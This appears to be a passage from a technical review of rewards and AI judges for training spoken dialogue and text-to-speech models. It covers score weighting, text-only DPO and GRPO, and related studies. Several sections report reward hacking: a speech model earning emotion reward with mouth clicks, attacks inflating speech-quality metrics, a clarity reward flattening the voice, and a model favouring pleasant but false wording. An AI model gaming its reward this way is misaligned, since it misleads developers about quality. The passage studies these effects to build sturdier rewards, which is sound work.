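In the first task set by Chiang and colleagues, the judge checked one recording against a written list of what to listen for. In the counterfactual audit, the judge had to recognise the user's emotion, work out what it called for, and choose between two replies, so Gemini-3-Pro's 76.5% on the perception probe is a closer comparison with the first task than its 65.3% on the full judgment. The styles in the first task, such as a sob, a whisper or a two-second scream, were also easier to hear than the mild emotions that students identified only 62% of the time.

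The two studies also measured success differently. Chiang and colleagues compared Gemini with individual people, so it could agree with people as often as they agreed with each other, which was often not the case, and still make many mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared judges with fixed answers. On their single-turn items, Gemini-3-Pro also did about as well as people, which fits Chiang and colleagues' result. The main gap between the judges and people appears in the multi-turn items, and Chiang and colleagues tested nothing like them. Chiang and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that audio models can evaluate spoken dialogue models in general.

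Related work on voice agents suggests that stating the requirement may matter most. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on calls in which the words stayed the same but the correct action depended on the sound. For the 23 systems that could also work from a transcript, Mangla measured how much hearing the call improved their actions, then subtracted the change for a pipeline that only read transcripts. Of these systems, 18 clearly gained more than the pipeline when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but only one did when the rule was left unstated. The two sets of calls differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a scoring prompt should specify which tone suits which situation instead of asking for "appropriate" delivery.

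Mangla's comparison would also be an easy way to check an audio judge. A developer can run the judge on the recordings and again on their transcripts, then compare both sets of delivery scores with listeners' ratings. If the scores from the recordings are no closer to those ratings than the scores from the transcripts, the judge is scoring the words.

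## Training on separated scores

A developer with separate scores for content and delivery still has to turn them into one training signal, and the separation can be lost at that step. Suppose reply A scores 4 for content and 2 for delivery, while reply B scores 2 and 5. On the rubric that Chen and colleagues gave their raters, a content score of 2 describes an answer likely to mislead the user. With equal weights, B nevertheless wins by 3.5 to 3.0. If content has weight $\alpha$ and delivery has weight $1 - \alpha$, A wins only when

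$$4\alpha + 2(1 - \alpha) > 2\alpha + 5(1 - \alpha), \qquad \text{that is, when } \alpha > 0.6$$

Chen and colleagues used equal weights to build the preference pairs for some of their experiments. For each prompt, an AI judge scored eight spoken replies on both scales. The researchers paired the replies with the highest and lowest averages, and kept the pair if the averages differed by at least 0.5. If A and B were those two replies, the pair would just qualify, with B labelled as better. Training would then make B's errors more likely, even though the judge had detected them.

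Content influences an equally weighted average more than delivery does, because content varied more in the human ratings described earlier. If the two scores vary independently, content accounts for about 73% of the variance in the average for VITA-Audio and 64% for Kimi-Audio. Pairs like A and B are therefore probably a minority for these models. They could become more common during training, because once a model's answers to a prompt are all about equally good in content, delivery determines which one scores highest.

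### Weights, thresholds and content first

A developer can avoid the wrong label by setting a minimum content score, or by ranking replies on content and using delivery only to break ties. The table applies these rules to three pairs of replies, listing each reply's content score and then its delivery score.

| Pair | Equal weights | Content of at least 3, then delivery | Content first |
|---|---|---|---|
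| A (4, 2) or B (2, 5) | B | A | A |
| C (5, 3) or D (3, 5) | Tie | D | C |
| E (5, 1) or F (4, 5) | F | F | E |

Both alternatives get the first pair right, but each makes a questionable choice in another pair. The threshold rule picks D, a partly right answer, over a fully correct answer in an acceptable voice. Ranking by content first picks E, which might be a perfectly worded diagnosis in a cheerful voice, over a slightly less complete diagnosis in a sober voice.

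A weighted sum with 70% of the weight on content selects A, C and F, which seems the best set of choices. But it still ranks a reply scoring 2 for content and 5 for delivery above one scoring 3 and 1, by 2.9 to 2.4, so it works better with a threshold added. When scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5, a content weight above 80% is equivalent to ranking by content first, because one point of content outweighs the largest possible difference in delivery.

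Ranking replies by content and using delivery only to break ties works badly with averaged scores, because they rarely tie. A reply with 4.1 for content would always beat one with 4.0, although the AI judges that Chen and colleagues tested differed from human raters by at least half a point on average. Treating small gaps as ties can make the rankings circular. If delivery decides whenever content scores differ by less than 0.5, consider three replies with content scores of 4.0, 3.7 and 3.4 and delivery scores of 2, 3 and 4. The second reply beats the first and the third beats the second, both on delivery, but the first beats the third because their content scores differ by 0.6. No reward model can assign scores that fit all three rankings. Rounding the content scores before comparing them avoids this problem.

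Another approach is to judge each prompt's replies on only one quality. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on text-to-speech, randomly assigns each prompt to one reward, with adjustable probabilities, so that rewards on different scales never have to be added. If training uses only which of two replies scored higher, A gains overall when more than half of the prompts are assigned to content. This threshold is lower than 60% because it no longer matters that B's lead on delivery is larger than A's lead on content. But on the prompts assigned to delivery, training still reinforces B, including its errors.

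### Comparing delivery only when the words match

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* keeps the scores separate, using different sets of pairs for content (51,100 pairs), sound quality (32,000), intelligibility (61,000) and emotion (21,600). A and B have different words, so they could appear only in the content set, where A would be preferred. To teach delivery, the researchers would compare two recordings of A's words.

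They trained on all the pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the reward model. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. For content pairs, the researchers counted only the text tokens in each log-probability. For the other pairs, the words are the same in both replies, so the text terms cancel and only the speech tokens affect the loss. The same parameters produce both kinds of token, so an update aimed at one can still disturb the other.

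Training on one set of pairs mainly improved the quality that set targeted, while training on all the sets improved both content and naturalness. For the content pairs, updating only the text tokens gave stronger and more stable results than updating text and speech tokens together.

Two of the separate scores measure something narrower than a developer might want. The text model judged content on coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation, so it might well accept a fluent but false answer about warfarin. The emotion score measures how closely a reply's tone matches that of the person who spoke at that point in the original telephone call. If the model says something different from what that person said, the same tone may not suit its words.

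### Preferences for text, examples for speech

Chen and colleagues also restrict preference updates to text tokens, but they teach delivery with examples instead of preferences. At each step, the model produces four spoken replies to a prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores them from 1 to 5. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

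Each reply has one score but hundreds of tokens. GRPO gives every speech token the same credit as every text token when it is applied to all of them. Chen and colleagues measured the resulting updates and found that the useful signal was concentrated in the text tokens. The updates to speech tokens were mostly noise, which can build up over a long reply and make the voice drift.

Their method therefore combines text-only GRPO with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies token by token:

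$$L = (1 - \lambda_t)\, L_{\text{supervised}} + \lambda_t\, L_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

The supervised part covers text and speech, and it keeps the voice close to the examples. The weight $\lambda_t$ changes at each step $t$ according to the scores $R$ of the four replies:

$$\lambda_t^{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(R_{\max} - 3)\big) \times \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{4}$$

The middle factor is close to 1 when the best reply scores well above 3 and close to 0 when it scores well below. The constant $k$ sets how abruptly it changes. The last factor is large when the scores are far apart. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2.5 and give preferences a weight of up to 0.5, while four scores of 2 give them no weight. The researchers smooth the weight over time. It started at 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55.

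The table compares versions of VITA-Audio. The content column gives the average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, graded on the model's text. The expressiveness column gives the average score on VStyle, a benchmark that rates spoken replies on requested voices, style, role play and empathy.

| Training | Tokens updated by preferences | Content | Expressiveness |
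|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 51.9 | 2.55 |
| Supervised only | | 50.0 | 2.59 |
| DPO | All | 48.3 | 1.22 |
| DPO | Text | 52.1 | 2.56 |
| GRPO | All | 52.0 | 2.43 |
| GRPO | Text | 53.1 | 2.56 |
| Supervised and GRPO, equal weights | All | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| Supervised and GRPO, equal weights | Text | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Supervised and GRPO, changing weight | All | 48.84 | 2.50 |
| Supervised and GRPO, changing weight | Text | 55.24 | 2.92 |

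With equal weights, training on all tokens made the model worse than the original on both measures, while training on text tokens made it slightly better on both. DPO on all tokens did the most damage. It lowered VITA-Audio's empathy score from 4.01 to 1.05 and its average on a separate set of knowledge and reasoning tests from 55.0 to 35.1. It also lowered Kimi-Audio's expressiveness from 2.56 to 1.70. The equal-weight rule for choosing pairs cannot be the main cause, because text-only DPO used the same rule and left VITA-Audio's expressiveness intact.

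On a test of refusing harmful requests, even text-only DPO lowered VITA-Audio's score from 94.1 to 71.3, not much better than the 65.0 it scored with DPO on all tokens. The full method, which uses a changing weight, scored 97.1.

The rise in expressiveness to 2.92 is harder to interpret than the rise in content. Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the training reward and judged VStyle, so the model may have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. Gemini had also agreed only weakly with people about which of VITA-Audio's replies to a prompt had the best delivery. VStyle scores also depend on words. Text-only DPO raised the empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38 without directly training the speech tokens.

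The model learns to produce speech tokens only from examples, so its tone depends on what those examples contain. About 1,800 of the 13,510 training examples deal with emotion, volume or pace. If listeners dislike how the model delivers bad news, the developer has to record or synthesise better examples, because this method cannot use their preferences to correct the voice directly.

### How a voice can still change the words

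In this method, preference training changes only the text tokens, but the preferences come from scores of the spoken reply. Chen and colleagues give three reward prompts. The first asks for a single score for "content and delivery", the second for a score for the voice alone, and the third for a content score, with instructions to ignore the voice. The paper does not specify which prompt produced the reward during training. A warm voice raises the score under the first prompt by design, and it could also affect the score under the third because the judge still hears it.

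Restricting the update to text can then misdirect the credit. If B's warm voice wins the comparison, none of the credit goes to the speech tokens that produced the warmth, and all of it goes to B's words. In the notation introduced earlier, the average reward for writing the words $w$ is

$$E[r \mid w] = C(x, w) + E[D(a) + I(x, w, a) \mid w]$$

If the second term is the same for all wordings, the voice adds only noise, which slows learning but does not favour wrong answers. However, the term will often vary with the wording, because how the speech sounds depends on the text. A reply that opens with "I'm so glad you asked" will probably sound warmer than one that opens with "No". The model can therefore raise its reward by choosing words that sound good in its voice, whether or not they are true.

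Scoring the text alone removes the second term, and *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* does this for its content pairs. Human ratings of helpfulness cannot show whether the problem affected Chen and colleagues' model, because the raters heard both voices, although they were told to ignore how pleasant a voice was unless it made the content hard to understand. The separate knowledge and reasoning tests are better evidence because they were marked from text. The full method raised VITA-Audio's score on them from 55.0 to 57.6 and Kimi-Audio's from 69.1 to 70.8, so any reward for pleasant-sounding words was too weak to cancel the gains in accuracy, at least on those questions.

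### Earning an emotion score with mouth clicks

Training speech tokens on a delivery score carries a different risk, which text-to-speech researchers have studied in more detail. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech model, to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful on request. The reward came from a model that recognises emotion in recordings. They started with an existing method, DiffRO, which calculates how each small change in the speech would alter the reward and adjusts the speech model accordingly. The speech model learned to get high rewards by adding mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t".

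The researchers' remedy was to retrain the emotion recogniser in three ways so that such tricks would be less likely to fool it.

- They softened the training labels. A recording labelled "angry" counts as 92% angry and 2% each of the other four emotions, which discourages extreme confidence.
- They mixed a segment of one recording into another and divided the label between the two emotions according to the length and energy of the added segment. A brief sound should then change the verdict only slightly.
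- They altered the recogniser's internal representation of each recording in the direction that would mislead it most, and trained it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each version on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Supervised training | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 | 3.61 |
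| DiffRO with the retrained recogniser | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The retrained recogniser improved naturalness by 0.20 points over ordinary DiffRO, which is more than the published margins of error would explain. The 0.13-point gain in emotion is less certain. DiffRO's naturalness score is within the margin of error of the original model's, so the ratings alone are weak evidence that DiffRO made the speech worse, and the clicks the researchers heard are clearer evidence.

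Wang and colleagues also tested the recogniser on unfamiliar recordings. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on a Mandarin collection, but only from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English one. These gains are encouraging, but accuracy does not measure how easily a speech model can fool the recogniser.

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, measured how easily an attacker could inflate the scores of four programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. They trained the attacker to make small changes to recordings, and counted a success when the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure of the speech got worse. The attacker succeeded on 90% of recordings against NISQA, 21% against SSL-MOS, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS. UTMOS, which *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*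 used for its sound-quality pairs, therefore looks like a good choice, although other attacks have severely degraded speech without lowering its UTMOS score.

They then retrained SSL-MOS on successful attacks to harden it. This mostly helped against the same kind of attack. Against attacks through a different audio encoder, the success rate rose from about 7% to between 13% and 16%, and retraining on random changes worked as well as retraining on real attacks. The retrained versions also agreed less with human ratings on unfamiliar kinds of recordings.

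Hardening did help in one practical test. When Alavi and Williamson trained a noise-removal model to raise the original SSL-MOS score, a standard quality measure fell by 0.23 points. With the hardened version, it fell by only 0.03, although two other measures dropped in both cases. Alavi and Williamson did not test *RRPO*'s emotion recogniser, but their results suggest that its protection may not extend far beyond the tricks it was trained to resist.

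### A reward for clarity that flattened the voice

A reward can also damage delivery if it leaves part of it out. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, used GRPO to train a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres. The reward combined how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe the speech with how probable the speech tokens were. Training cut the share of wrongly transcribed characters from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system compared, but it also reduced pitch variation, making the speech almost monotone.

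In blind comparisons, 27 people chose which recording had more natural pitch and flow. The model's Elo rating fell from 1150 to 754, which means listeners would choose the original model about 91% of the time. When the researchers then added a reward for resembling the target speaker, the error rate rose to 42.63%, partly because the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

Shin and colleagues had combined the parts of the reward with a harmonic mean, which pulls the total towards the weakest part. But no method of combining scores can preserve a quality that the reward leaves out. A harmonic mean also wouldn't correct the earlier example, where it gives A 2.67 and B 2.86.

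To address this, in each of three rounds they collected 200 new human preferences between recordings and trained on them with DPO.

| Version | Wrong characters | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO for clarity | 2.20% | 754 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

All three versions were far more popular than the monotone one, but only the second beat the original. It led by 40 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. With 596 votes spread over nine systems, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The experiment is strong evidence that a clarity reward can flatten speech and that a few hundred human choices can avoid this, but only weak evidence that those choices improve a model that already sounds good.

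Other text-to-speech researchers add a reward for style. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) pairs a pronunciation reward with one for sounding like expert recordings. The style reward comes from a model trained to score those recordings above synthetic speech, so it may be detecting synthetic speech instead of judging style, a weakness discussed earlier.

The models in these experiments read out text they were given, so they could exploit a reward only through the sound. A spoken dialogue model can also change its words, which gives it more ways to raise a flawed score. Training it on a delivery score should therefore also favor sounds that the score overrates and neglect qualities that the score leaves out. The effects may differ in size, because Wang and colleagues used one male speaker and DiffRO exploits a reward more directly than GRPO or DPO does. Training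 speech tokens only on examples avoids these failures, but then the model cannot learn from preferences which tone suits which situation.

### Rewarding a tone that fits

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a reward to teach a spoken dialogue model to respond to tone. Their prompts are neutrally worded, but the speaker's voice conveys information that the words don't. For example, a user sounds either happy or angry as she says that the city plans to build a mall near her house. The prompts also cover sarcasm and cases where the right answer depends on the speaker's age or gender.

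The reward is a single score from 1 to 5 for how well a reply suits the user. A reply gets a 5 if its words and voice both respond to how the user sounds, a 4 if the words do but the voice is neutral, a 2 if it answers a sad user flatly, and a 1 if it answers a sad user cheerfully. Separate programs transcribe the user and the reply, label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and describe the tone of the reply. GPT-4.1 then scores the reply from this written account. The researchers trained the labelling programs on the same sentences spoken in different styles to stop the emotion and sarcasm labels from depending on the words.

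When the judge used predicted labels, its scores correlated at 0.723 with those of human experts, compared with 0.618 for an audio model that heard the recordings. With correct labels for the user, the correlation was 0.776. Removing the description of the reply's tone lowered that only to 0.757, so the experts' scores seem to have depended mostly on the words of the reply. The voice also affected their scores, which averaged from 3.97 to 4.47 when four speech programs spoke the same suitable replies.

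Yang and colleagues first trained Kimi-Audio on example replies. The full judge was too slow to use during GRPO, so they had it score 320,000 replies from the trained Kimi-Audio and trained a faster reward model on those scores. They then ran GRPO with eight replies per prompt, using the faster model's scores as the reward. The listeners in the table are ten people who had not seen the scoring rules.

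| Version of Kimi-Audio | Automatic judge | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.350 | 2.699 |
| Trained on examples | 3.955 | 3.996 |
| Trained on examples, then GRPO | 4.382 | 4.303 |

GRPO raised the automatic judge's scores by 0.43 points and the listeners' scores by 0.31. A smaller gain from listeners is to be expected, because the reward model was trained on a version of that judge. Most of the gain remained, so the model had not merely learned to raise its automatic score. With GRPO, a model first trained on 20 hours of examples also did better than one trained on 100 hours of examples alone.

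Yang and colleagues applied one reward to text and speech tokens together, the approach that had worked poorly for Chen and colleagues. They also used a much stronger penalty (a coefficient of 0.2 compared with 0.01) to limit how far the model could move from its starting point. When they used only five hours of examples, the model produced too few good replies for the reward model to learn from, and GRPO brought no improvement. Even in Chen and colleagues' tests, GRPO on all tokens slightly raised Kimi-Audio's expressiveness, from 2.56 to 2.65. Updating speech tokens with a reward can therefore work when the reward tracks tone reasonably well and the model already produces some good replies.

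The scoring rules for *ParaS2S* cover whether a reply is friendly, helpful and suited to the user, but not whether it is true. A gentle answer that wrongly tells a worried caller ibuprofen is fine with warfarin could score 5. In this method, the penalty for moving away from the starting model protects content. Scores on a general test of knowledge and instruction following stayed largely intact with the penalty and fell significantly without it. But the penalty only preserves existing behaviour, so if the model already gives the wrong answer some of the time, the penalty does not favour the right one. A developer could add a content threshold by having a text model check each reply's words before the fit score counts. At the batch size Yang and colleagues used, this would add 256 checks per training step.
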